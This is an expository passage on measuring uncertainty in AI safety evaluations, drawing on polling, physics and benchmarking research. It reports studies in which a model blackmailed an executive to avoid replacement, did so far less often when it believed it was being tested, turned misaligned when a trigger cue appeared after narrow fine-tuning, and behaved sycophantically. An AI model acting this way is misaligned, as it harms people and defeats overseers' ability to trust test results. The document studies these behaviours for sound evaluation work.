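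A model's context also includes the software around it. A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times to complete one task, for example to let it use tools or review its own answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One benchmark used 500 multiple-choice questions about opinions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The score was the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's view.

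The largest effects came from a scaffold called map-reduce, in which the model splits a task into parts, answers each in a separate call, and then combines the answers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post on the experiment, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic, with its score falling from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick became less so, rising from 11.0% to 29.8%. With 500 questions, the standard error of such a change is about 3 points at most, so chance can't account for either. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to less than 3, so the scaffold may have largely overridden their own tendencies.

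The answer format may explain part of this. In map-reduce, the calls that handle the separate parts rarely see the answer options, so the model treats the questions as open-ended. Gringras gave five models 70 of the sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the models scored 20 points higher on average in the open-ended form. Llama 4 gained 14 points, which fits its improvement under map-reduce. But Opus gained 33 points from open-ended questions and lost 17 under map-reduce, so the missing options can't be the whole explanation.

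The two formats are also scored differently, since a program extracts the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scores the open-ended ones. On a test of social bias, the earlier post reported a gap of 16.2 points between the formats, but the October 2026 paper reported 4.8. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both, so only the multiple-choice score changed. Gringras also found that using a keyword-based program to detect refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

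The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes across all models and benchmarks. This share can be small despite the large shifts in sycophancy because opposite effects cancel in the average. Using the pooled figure to set the interval for one model would therefore be a mistake. If a firm plans to run Opus inside map-reduce, a sycophancy rate from direct calls estimates the wrong quantity, however precise it is. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately, which seems right because even the direction of the effect depends on the model.

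### Misalignment that depends on a cue

A prompt can also contain a cue that a model learned to react to in training. Researchers have found that fine-tuning (further training) a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied whether this effect disappears when developers mix the bad training examples with harmless ones.

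In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then sampled 100 answers to each of several general questions and to each version of those questions with a sea or fishing theme. For three selected questions, the general versions produced no misaligned answers, while the themed versions produced 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. Only the 8.7% rate differs clearly from zero on its own. The 4.3% rate is about four misaligned answers in 100, and comparing that with none in 100 gives a p-value of about 0.12.

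A second experiment gives much stronger evidence. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On the standard eight-question test, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format each answer as a Python string, 22.3% were. Each condition had about 2,400 answers from three separately trained copies of the model, so rerun noise can't explain the difference.

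A tester could have paraphrased the eight questions a hundred times without mentioning code and found almost no between-wording variance. The resulting interval, close to zero, would be right for those prompts but would badly understate the variance for people who use the model for programming. The tester would need to include prompts that resemble the training data, which is difficult without knowing what the data contained. These models had deliberately harmful training, though, so the experiments don't show how common such cues are in models on general release.

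Harmful examples can have a similar effect when they appear in the prompt, without fine-tuning. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), broad misalignment is more common when the prompt presents harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it presents them as evidence to consult. The size of the effect depends on the model and the examples. The experiments used several prompt templates, new sets of examples and new questions, so the result is much less likely to come from the wording of one template.

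## Election polls and expert forecasts: how far stated intervals fall short

Nobody knows a model's true violation rate over all reasonable wordings of a prompt, so testers can rarely check whether an interval contains it. Pollsters can check their intervals against the election result. Errors in US state polls have been about twice as large as most stated margins imply. Forecasters and physicists have also published intervals that were too narrow, and testers can borrow the methods these fields use to widen intervals.

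### What a poll's margin of error leaves out

When a pollster questions *n* people drawn at random and a share *p* of them supports a candidate, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 800 people and even support, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. This is the polling version of the naive interval, since it allows only for chance in who the pollster reached. In a two-candidate race, the margin of error on the lead is twice as large, because overestimating one candidate means underestimating the other by the same amount.

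The simple formula can understate even sampling error. Pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the electorate, so if young people are 20% of voters but 10% of the sample, each young respondent counts double. Unequal weights make the result depend more on a few people, which raises its variance. The design effect is the actual variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) reports that weighting should raise the standard error of some leading polls by 30%. That is a design effect of 1.3² = 1.69, so 800 respondents give only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 473, and the margin should be 4.5 points. Most pollsters ignore this. In a sample of 96 polls for the 2012 Senate elections, only 19 gave a margin above the simple formula's,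 and 14 of those came from one firm, YouGov.

A design effect also arises when respondents come in groups whose members resemble one another, as neighbours do. Test items that share a wording form such a group. In the earlier example with 400 items and a wording standard deviation of 4 points, using a single wording raised the variance from 4 to 20. This is a design effect of 5, so the 400 items gave only as much precision as 80 independent items. On the same assumptions, 10,000 items in one wording would give as much precision as 99 independent items, and no number of items could give more than the precision of 100.

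Survey researchers use the term total survey error for the sum of sampling error and everything else that can go wrong. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues list four other sources:

- Frame error: the list from which the pollster draws people doesn't match the electorate, for example because it includes people who won't vote.
- Nonresponse error: the people who answer differ from those who don't. More than 90% of the people contacted for election surveys don't respond.
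- Measurement error: the wording or order of the questions changes the answers.
- Specification error: respondents understand a question differently from the pollster.

Election polls can also be wrong because voters change their minds before election day. In model tests, sources of error include the judge and the prompt wording.

The classic example of measurement error is an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941. Pollsters asked one group whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% of the second group would forbid them. A larger sample would have measured both figures more precisely without bringing them closer together. Forbidding something is logically the same as not allowing it, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and some respondents may have seen a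 real difference. The rewrites of the insider-trading scenario raised the same doubt about whether the different wordings were equivalent.

### Thousands of polls and their results

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls that ended in the last three weeks of the campaign with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They excluded undecided respondents and third-party supporters, and measured each poll's error as the Republican's share in the poll minus the Republican's share of the two-party vote. The root mean square error was 3.5 points, whereas random sampling alone would produce about 1.8 points in a poll of 800 people.

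| Office | Polls | Actual error | Error from random sampling alone | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Errors and biases are in percentage points. The intervals behind the coverage figures use the simple formula, as most published margins do.

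The last column comes from a statistical model that separates errors common to all polls of an election from errors particular to each poll. For poll *i* in election *r*, with *n<sub>i</sub>* respondents and *t<sub>i</sub>* days before the vote, the model treats the result as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *p<sub>i</sub>* and variance *σ<sub>i</sub>*², where

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \text{logit}(v_r) + \alpha_r + \beta_r t_i, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} + \tau_r^2$$

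The logit is the log-odds, and *v<sub>r</sub>* is the actual vote share. The bias *α<sub>r</sub>* shifts every poll of the election in the same direction, and *β<sub>r</sub>* lets the bias change over time. The last term, *τ<sub>r</sub>*², is the extra variance between polls beyond random sampling. In Senate and governor elections, the average absolute bias was about 2 points, roughly as large as the sampling error. Extra variance alone could not have produced the observed errors. When the team simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual variance, each election's polling average came much closer to the result than the real average did.

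Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends partly on the statistical model. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues included consistent differences between polling firms in the variance, but a model with a term for each firm would count them as bias. Similarly, the effect of a prompt's wording is an unknown bias for a tester who has only the published insider-trading text, but a tester who has sampled forty wordings can estimate it as part of the variance.

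Late changes of mind among voters don't seem to explain the errors, because the average error was about the same a month before the vote as a week before it. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) cautions that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election.

Kotak and Moore (2022), in *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate*, found even lower coverage. They counted an interval as correct if the candidate's share of the vote fell within the poll's stated margin. The sample was 1,400 polls from before the 2008, 2012 and 2016 general elections and several Iowa and New Hampshire primaries, according to Laura Counts's University of California article on an earlier version of the study. In the final week before an election, 60% of the intervals contained the result, compared with only about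 half ten weeks before. Because errors for candidates in the same poll are related, Kotak and Moore repeated the analysis with one score per poll and reached the same conclusion.

Coverage of 60% is well below the 73% to 88% in the larger study. The primaries may be one reason, although Kotak and Moore found no significant difference in accuracy between primaries and general elections. Undecided voters may be another. If a poll puts two candidates on 46% and 44%, with 10% undecided, and the undecided voters split evenly, the result is 51% to 49%. Both candidates then fall outside a margin of 3.5 points, although the poll had the lead exactly right. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues avoided such misses by excluding undecided respondents.

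Kotak and Moore also asked people how accurate they thought polls were. Average confidence was 59.9%, compared with a historical accuracy of 49.7%. Telling people about the polls' poor record didn't make their confidence match it. A warning in a model's safety report that results may depend on wording would probably have little effect too, so testers should widen the interval itself to include the extra uncertainty.

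Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, found a similar shortfall in a larger and more recent collection of 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% of the polls missed the actual lead by more than the theoretical margin, when only 5% should have. The theoretical margin on the lead was about 7 points, but an interval would have needed about 13 points either way to contain 95% of the results.

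### Why doubling the margin is a poor general rule

These studies have led people to assume that the real margin is twice the stated one. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a reader objects that bias doesn't normally shrink as the sample grows. Very large polls that recruit volunteers online often have larger errors than small, careful ones. One of the 2018 study's authors agrees, and says the factor of two was a convenient summary that shouldn't be treated as a general principle.

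A calculation shows how much this matters. If a poll of 800 has a total error of 3.5 points and a sampling error of 1.8, the remaining error is √(3.5² − 1.8²) ≈ 3.0 points. Now suppose that a poll of 20,000 has the same remaining error. Its stated margin is 0.7 points, and doubling that gives 1.4. Adding the two variances instead gives

$$1.96\sqrt{0.35^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 5.9$$

so the doubled margin is still far too narrow. Model tests have the same problem. In the earlier example, the correct standard error for a single wording was about twice the naive one at 400 items but ten times at 10,000. A fixed factor taken from polls would therefore be wrong for most tests, sometimes badly.

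### Forecasts and measurements with the same fault

People who estimate intervals by judgement usually make them too narrow. In 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that should contain the true value half the time. Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside, according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.6 times as wide. But Alpert and Raiffa rejected the simple advice to widen every range, because the shortfall varied so much between questions and between people.

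The stated intervals for scientific measurements are also too narrow, though they are based on more data. Youden reports in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same physical constant, their values almost always differed by many times the stated error. He considered the stated error irrelevant to the true one.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> of the same quantity, with stated standard uncertainties *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, and calculated

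$$z = \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}$$

If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed a bell curve, *z* would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs, and 95% of pairs would have a *z* below 1.96. The last column below shows the *z* value that 95% of pairs actually fell below, divided by 1.96.

| Field | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Limit containing 95% of pairs | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|
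| Medical research | 18% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 9.0 | 4.6 |

The right factor for widening an interval also depends on the confidence level, because large errors were far more common than a bell curve predicts. In medical research, doubling every uncertainty would be slightly more than enough for 95% intervals. But 0.3% of the pairs had a *z* above 10. Doubling the uncertainties would reduce a *z* of 10 to 5, and a bell curve would produce a value that large less than once in a million pairs. A tester who widens a 95% interval by a factor based on past errors shouldn't use the same factor for a 99.9% limit on a violation rate.

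In the comparisons between laboratories, each laboratory measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or the other laboratories' results. Bailey included these comparisons because expectations may influence results in the other fields. Results disagreed most in these blind comparisons, as would happen if researchers elsewhere tend to settle on values near the accepted one. This is only suggestive, because the laboratories also varied in quality and subject.

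The M4 competition tested forecasting methods on a large collection of data series and evaluated their prediction intervals as well as their single forecasts (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*). Some methods produced intervals that came close to their stated coverage. These forecasters have an advantage over someone estimating a constant, because they can hold back the end of each series, compare their intervals with it thousands of times, and correct the method. A tester with a large set of prompt wordings can check and correct intervals in much the same way.

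### Three ways to widen an interval, applied to wordings

The simplest correction is to multiply the stated margin by a factor taken from past misses. For each past estimate, the tester divides the miss by the stated margin. The factor is the value that 95% of these ratios don't exceed. Morris's figures give a factor of roughly 13/7 ≈ 1.9 for the lead in a poll. To apply the method to prompt wording, a tester could take 50 earlier tests that each used one prompt, rerun each test with many held-out wordings, and treat the average over those wordings as the true value. If 95% of the misses were within 2.5 times the stated margin, the next margin should be 2.5 times as wide. This works only if the new test has about as many items as the old ones and the models are about as sensitive to wording.

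Particle physicists use a scale factor when measurements disagree by more than their stated errors allow. Let *N* measurements *x<sub>i</sub>* have standard errors *u<sub>i</sub>*, and let *x̄* be their average, in which more precise measurements get more weight. The factor is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{u_i^2}}$$

If the stated errors are right, *S* should be close to 1. Physicists multiply the standard error of the average by *S* only when *S* is larger than 1.

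Suppose a tester runs a scenario about 280 times in each of five wordings and gets violation rates of 12%, 15%, 9%, 18% and 11%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The average is 13%, with a standard error of 2/√5 ≈ 0.9, so the interval that ignores disagreement is plus or minus 1.8 points. The differences from the average are −1, 2, −4, 5 and −2, and their squares add up to 50. Therefore

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{50/2^2}{5-1}} = \sqrt{3.125} \approx 1.77$$

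The standard error rises to 1.6 points and the margin to 3.1. Because the five standard errors are equal, the tester would get the same result by treating the five rates as a sample of wordings. With only five wordings, the multiplier should be 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of 4.4 points.

The scale factor works less well when some wordings have many more runs than others. A wording with 28,000 runs would have a standard error of 0.2 points and get 100 times the weight of one with 280, so the average would almost entirely reflect that wording. Multiplying the error by *S* doesn't correct the weights. Adding the between-wording variance to each wording's own variance before averaging corrects them by making them nearly equal.

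Conformal prediction sets an interval from errors on cases not used to make the estimate. The tester keeps the estimate of 13%, writes 19 more wordings in the same way, runs each one 280 times, and records how far each rate falls from 13%. If the largest miss is 9 points, the interval for the next wording is 13 ± 9, or 4% to 22%. If the next wording comes from the same source as the 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest miss, so the chance that the new rate falls outside the interval is at most 1 in 20. With 99 held-out wordings, the tester would use the 95th smallest miss, so a single unusual wording would no longer set the width. With only five, the tester could guarantee at most 5/6 coverage, or 83%.

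This argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution, which is why *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) calls such guarantees distribution-free. The guarantee applies to the measured rate under the new wording, including rerun noise, so the next test needs the same number of runs as the earlier ones. The 95% is an average over many uses of the method, so one unlucky set of 19 wordings can give an interval that is too narrow.

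No earlier step of the procedure may have used the held-out wordings. The forecasting program scalecast uses a simple version of the method, and its documentation, *Confidence Intervals*, warns that the intervals can overfit the data that set their width. A tester who tries several prompts and picks the one that best matches the held-out wordings makes the same mistake.

Past errors are also a poor guide when conditions change. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tested 95% intervals on data from 23 countries for 2016 to 2018. Over the whole year, two kinds of interval based on past forecast errors had coverage of 91% and 86%, and a conventional statistical model had 93%. In winter, the statistical model's coverage fell to 85%, while the other two had 89% and 86%. For prompts, a similar change might be a new version of the AI model,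 or users who write differently from whoever wrote the held-out wordings.

### When all the polls are wrong together

Pollsters start with a procedure for drawing people from a population, even if many of those people don't respond. Evaluators who test a model have no list of all reasonable wordings to draw from, so they write their own or have a model write them, and the interval covers only wordings from that source. But they can put the same scenario to the same model in hundreds of wordings, whereas a pollster can't ask one person the same question a hundred times and expect independent answers.

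A more serious difference is that tests of prompt wording have no true result to check against. An election result shows a poll's total error, including errors that no pollster had thought of. Held-out wordings show only how much the rate varies between wordings. If every wording gives a rate that is too low, all three methods of widening will leave the interval in the wrong place, and close agreement between the wordings does not rule this out.

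Shared error of this kind contributed to the surprise of the 2016 presidential election. The day before the vote, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Donald Trump did about 2 points better than forecast, and because the polls in many states erred in the same direction, he won nearly all the key swing states. Averaging ten independent polls of 800 people reduces the sampling error to under 0.6 points but leaves a shared bias of 2 points unchanged.

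Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the polling biases for different offices in the same state. Safety tests that use the same style of system prompt could have correlated errors in the same way. If the model reacts to that style, low violation rates on all the tests are weaker evidence than the same rates on independent tests.

A researcher who worked on a study of 6,375 polls for 318 Senate elections reports, in a comment on *Survey Statistics*, that errors have become smaller but more uniform. The spread between polls may therefore be an even poorer guide to the error they share.

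All the wordings of a model test can share an error if the model recognises each as a test and behaves differently as a result. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

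The comparison doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the lower rate. The model chose what to say about the situation, and it may have been more likely to treat it as real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. If the belief did cause the whole difference, a tester could write a hundred wordings that the model always took for a test, find a rate close to 6.5% in each, and report a narrow interval around that figure, even though the rate was eight times as high when the model thought the situation was real. A test could also overstate the rate if a model treats an obviously staged scenario as fiction and plays the villain.

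Bailey gives an example from physics of an error that nobody had thought to look for. For the first five years of a particle collider near Geneva, electric trains disturbed measurements of the Z boson's mass. Current leaked from the railway line, flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and altered the magnetic field. Repeating a measurement under the same conditions can't expose such an error. Researchers found the cause only after better monitoring showed unexpected changes in the field.

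To check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, the tester has to vary the features that might give the test away, such as invented company names, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a dilemma with only two ways out. If removing these features changes the violation rate, the estimate should include the difference as a shift. If the rate stays the same, the model may have ignored the features, or it may still recognise the test from something else. Records from real use would be a better check, though misconduct is harder to spot there and the model has different opportunities to misbehave.

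### The same instructions for people and models

Survey research has decades of evidence on how wording affects people, which would be useful if models reacted in the same way. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared the two in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* by giving ten versions of the same instructions to people and to five open models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and each person saw only one version per task. The models answered 100 times.

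Li and colleagues measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.22 for models (standard deviation 0.14). The higher average for people probably reflects chance, because ten answers give a much rougher distribution than 100. Changing only a conjunction in the instructions gave 0.31 and 0.32 for people on the two tasks, close to their overall average, and no more than 0.10 for any model.

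The divergence therefore depended strongly on which change was made for models, but hardly for people. Reversing the label order in the offensiveness task gave a divergence of 0.32 for people and between 0.18 and 0.48 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and label order affect people less than models. But they chose six of the nine altered versions because those had the largest, medium or smallest effects on the models, which made a wide range for models likely.

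Eight of the 18 changes also had a statistically significant effect on people's answers, including reversed labels in the offensiveness task and misspelt labels in the emotion task. That count may be too high, because the significance test treated the answers as independent even though each person labelled 20 texts. Replacing the labels with near-synonyms or a different scale had large effects on both people and models.

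The result for typing errors agrees with the only earlier comparison that Li and colleagues know of, by Tjuatja and colleagues in 2024. That study used survey-style questions and found that commercial models reacted to changes that barely altered people's answers. Human surveys can suggest which features of a prompt to vary, such as the order and names of the answer options, but they can't be used to estimate a model's between-wording variance, because the model may react strongly to a change that people would hardly notice.

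## Estimating a model's scores over many prompts on a limited budget

Testers can't get a model's between-wording variance from surveys of people, so they have to measure it on the model itself, which can take many calls. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running all of them in 100 wordings takes 1.4 million calls per model.

Estimating the average score over wordings takes far fewer calls than estimating how low the score falls under the worst 5% of them, which is the 5% quantile. For the average, a tester can divide the items among the wordings at random and run each item once. The quantile depends on the scores of individual wordings, which need more items each. Suppose a model's true score is 60% in each of 100 wordings, and the tester has a budget of 1,600 calls. Each wording then gets 16 items, and its measured score has a standard error of 12 points. About six of the wordings will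 score 38% or less by chance, so the 5% quantile will seem to be about 38% when it is really 60%.

### Filling in a table of templates and items

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that reduces this error by using the results for all the wordings to estimate the score of each one. It works with templates, which are fixed texts that can surround any item. The possible results form a table with a row for each template and a column for each item, where a cell contains 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. PromptEval runs the model on only a small share of the cells.

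To choose the cells, the program repeatedly takes a template with the fewest calls so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items that the template hasn't had yet. It then fits a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the effect *θ<sub>v</sub>* of template *v* and the difficulty *β<sub>i</sub>* of item *i*:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_v-\beta_i)}}$$

This is the Rasch model, which exam designers use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression that takes a few seconds on a laptop. Finally, the program fills each empty cell with its predicted probability, averages each row to get that template's score, and sorts the scores to find the quantiles.

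The next table shows part of an invented test. The numbers in brackets are template effects and item difficulties that the program fitted to the whole test. Predictions are in italics.

| Template | Item 1 (−2) | Item 2 (−1) | Item 3 (1) | Item 4 (2) | Average of the calls made | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | *0.95* | *0.88* | 1 | 0 | 50% | 71% |
| B (0) | 1 | *0.73* | *0.27* | 0 | 50% | 50% |
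| C (−1) | 1 | 0 | *0.12* | *0.05* | 50% | 29% |

The model got one of two items right with each template, so every template has the same simple average. The estimated scores also adjust for item difficulty, because template A had the two hardest items and template C the two easiest.

With 200 calls and 100 templates, each template has only two results, too few to estimate its effect separately. The better versions of PromptEval therefore predict the effect from features of the template, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or from an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text). This way, results from one template help estimate the effects of similar templates.

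The formula can't represent a template that helps on some items and hurts on others. Hua and colleagues found many answers that changed in this way, and PromptEval treats such changes as random. This matters little on a long test if the changes are scattered across the items. But if a template hurts only on long questions and happened to be tried mostly on short ones, its estimated score will be too high.

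### The test on MMLU

To check the method, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU in all 100 templates. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon. The team then hid most of the results and estimated the quantiles for each of the 57 subjects from between 200 and 1,600 calls. With 200 calls, less than 1% of the results for an average subject, the median estimate was accurate, but the extreme quantiles usually needed more. The team estimated that accurate quantiles take two to four times as many calls as a single-prompt run. For the whole of MMLU, that is 28,000 to 56,000 calls instead of 1.4 million.

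The advantage over simple averaging was smaller with 20 templates, since each template then had five times as many calls. The savings may also be smaller for recent models, because a model that gets nearly everything right makes few errors from which to estimate a template's effect. The same would apply to rare misconduct, since 1,600 calls at a 1% violation rate would produce about 16 violations, far too few to tell 100 templates apart.

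In the full results, scores varied more between templates when the test was shorter. Over all of MMLU the spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored highest under every template. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of about 10 points. Answers that change with the template could explain much of the difference, because their effects cancel out less on a short test. If a fifth of the answers were each right under a random half of the templates, the scores under 100 templates would typically span about 7 points with 250 questions but only about 1 with 14,000. Some of the spread may also come from the scoring method, because the LM Evaluation Harness, which the team used, normally scores MMLU by log-likelihood.

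Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and items grow, if the logistic model is correct. They don't give an interval for a quantile estimated from a test of ordinary size. If the 100 templates are a sample from a larger population, the sampling adds a second source of uncertainty. Even if the tester knew all 100 scores exactly, the 95% interval for the population's 5% quantile would run from the second-lowest score to the eleventh-lowest. With only 20 templates, there is a 36% chance that none of them scores at or below that quantile.

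### How many prompts are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many prompts a tester needs for the results to represent the whole population of prompts. They describe the scores across that population by their moments, such as the mean (the first) and the variance (the second). A sample of *n* prompts is large enough if each estimated moment has at most a 10% chance of being more than 0.01 from its true value. For the mean, 0.01 is one percentage point.

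To find *n*, the tester runs one reference model on 100 random prompts and treats the results as the whole population. The tester then draws many smaller subsets, compares their averages with the average of all 100, and picks the smallest size at which nearly all the subset averages are within a point of it. The other models need only that many prompts. Lior and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, with Llama as the reference. They report that the Llama runs cost $420 and the runs for each other model cost $60 to $100.

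If scores follow a bell curve with variance *σ*², estimating the mean takes about 2.7*σ*²/0.01² prompts. The variances below are from across the range that Lior and colleagues report for their five models on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA.

| Variance | Standard deviation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 points | 3 |
| 0.0003 | 1.7 points | 9 |
| 0.0031 | 5.6 points | 84 |
| 0.0051 | 7.1 points | 138 |

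The right number of prompts therefore varies widely between models, and a number chosen using a stable reference model would be far too small for a sensitive one. The procedure also can't return more than 100, because the average of a large subset of the 100 prompts is necessarily close to the average of all 100. In the last row, it would stop at about 67.

The error allowed in the variance estimate is too large to be useful. All the reported variances are below 0.01, so estimating every one as zero would still be within the allowed error. Estimating the standard deviation to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 50 prompts however sensitive the model is.

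The recipe runs every question in every prompt, which takes more calls than needed to estimate the mean alone. Lior and colleagues used 5,700 MMLU questions, so 84 prompts would take about 479,000 calls and give a standard error of 0.6 points for the average over wordings of those questions. If the tester ran each question once, with a prompt picked at random from the 84, 5,700 calls would give a standard error of at most 0.9 points. Full runs are more useful for comparing individual prompts, don't depend on a logistic model, and work directly with scores that aren't simply right or wrong.

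### Rankings of prompts and models

Developers often try several prompts and keep the best, but which prompt scores best may depend on the items in the test. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They tested the prompts on three small open models, using five random subsets of the items. Even with 200 items per subset, two subsets had the same best prompt at most 30% of the time. For Mistral on MMLU, each of the five subsets had a different best prompt.

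The rankings as a whole were more stable, with average rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.91 at 200 items. Bad prompts were easy to identify, and most of the reshuffling was among prompts with similar scores. It matters little which of these similar prompts a developer uses, but the top prompt's score is still a poor estimate of the model's ability because it is partly due to luck. The developer should therefore measure the chosen prompt again on new items.

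Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score over the subsets minus one standard error. This penalises prompts whose scores vary between subsets. They tested the rule by choosing a prompt on four subsets and scoring it on the fifth. In 18 combinations of model, test and subset size, the rule did better than choosing the highest average six times, worse four times and equally well eight times. Du and colleagues claim that it consistently matched or improved on the average for GSM8K, but it did worse in two of the nine GSM8K combinations.

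One likely reason for the weak result is that all the prompts were scored on the same items in each subset. A hard subset lowers every prompt's score, so much of the variation the rule penalises is common to all the prompts and is little help in telling which one is better. Comparing prompts by their score differences on the same items would remove this shared variation.

Model rankings have a similar problem. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) reused the PromptEval results to calculate how certain each model's rank is. For each MMLU subject, they compared every pair of models on the same questions and corrected for the number of comparisons. A model that is significantly worse than two of the 15 models and significantly better than five could rank anywhere from third to tenth. In abstract algebra, no two of the 15 models differed significantly.

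Neuhof and Benjamini then used a form of conformal prediction to combine the intervals from 47 subjects and predict a model's rank on a new subject. The combined interval runs from the 12th-lowest of the 47 lower limits to the 36th-lowest of the 47 upper limits. They chose narrow intervals, so the guaranteed coverage is only 45%. More importantly for prompt sensitivity, they averaged each question over the 100 templates before comparing the models, so the intervals don't cover a model's rank under a new wording. The same method could cover it if a tester calculated a rank interval for each template and then combined the intervals over templates instead of subjects.

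### Choosing which prompt to run next

A tester can also make fewer calls by using the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of prompts for which the model behaves as desired at more than a chosen rate, such as refusing at least 95% of the time. The program keeps a probability distribution over the true rate for each prompt, then runs the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

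Suppose every refusal rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first. After *n* refusals in *n* runs, the probability that the true rate is above a threshold *t* is 1 − *t*<sup>*n*+1</sup>. With a threshold of 80%, this probability passes 95% after 13 refusals, and the program can move on to prompts whose refusal rates are less certain. With a threshold of 95%, this takes 58 refusals.

This is probably why the savings depended on the threshold. On two agent tests, one of household tasks in a simulated home and one of web searches, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than dividing the runs equally among the prompts. On JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini and a threshold of 95%, it saved no runs. The model refused most of the requests almost every time, and the method kept rerunning them to confirm that their refusal rates were above the threshold. At thresholds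 of 80% or less, the method saved 54% to 84% of runs.

The prompts in these tests were separate requests and tasks, so the uncertainty that Kher and colleagues measure comes from rerunning a fixed set of prompts. But a tester could give the program 100 wordings of one scenario and estimate how many have a violation rate above 5%. PromptEval would be of little use there, because a single scenario gives it no other items to learn about each template from. To get the average violation rate, the tester should average the estimated rates of the 100 wordings rather than pool all the runs, because the program deliberately runs some wordings more often than others.

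### Agreement between reruns and narrower intervals

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, show how to make intervals narrower, although most of the evidence on wording suggests they should be wider. They plan five runs of each of 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which would give 4,400 results, and aim to estimate the average of all 4,400 from only 1,100.

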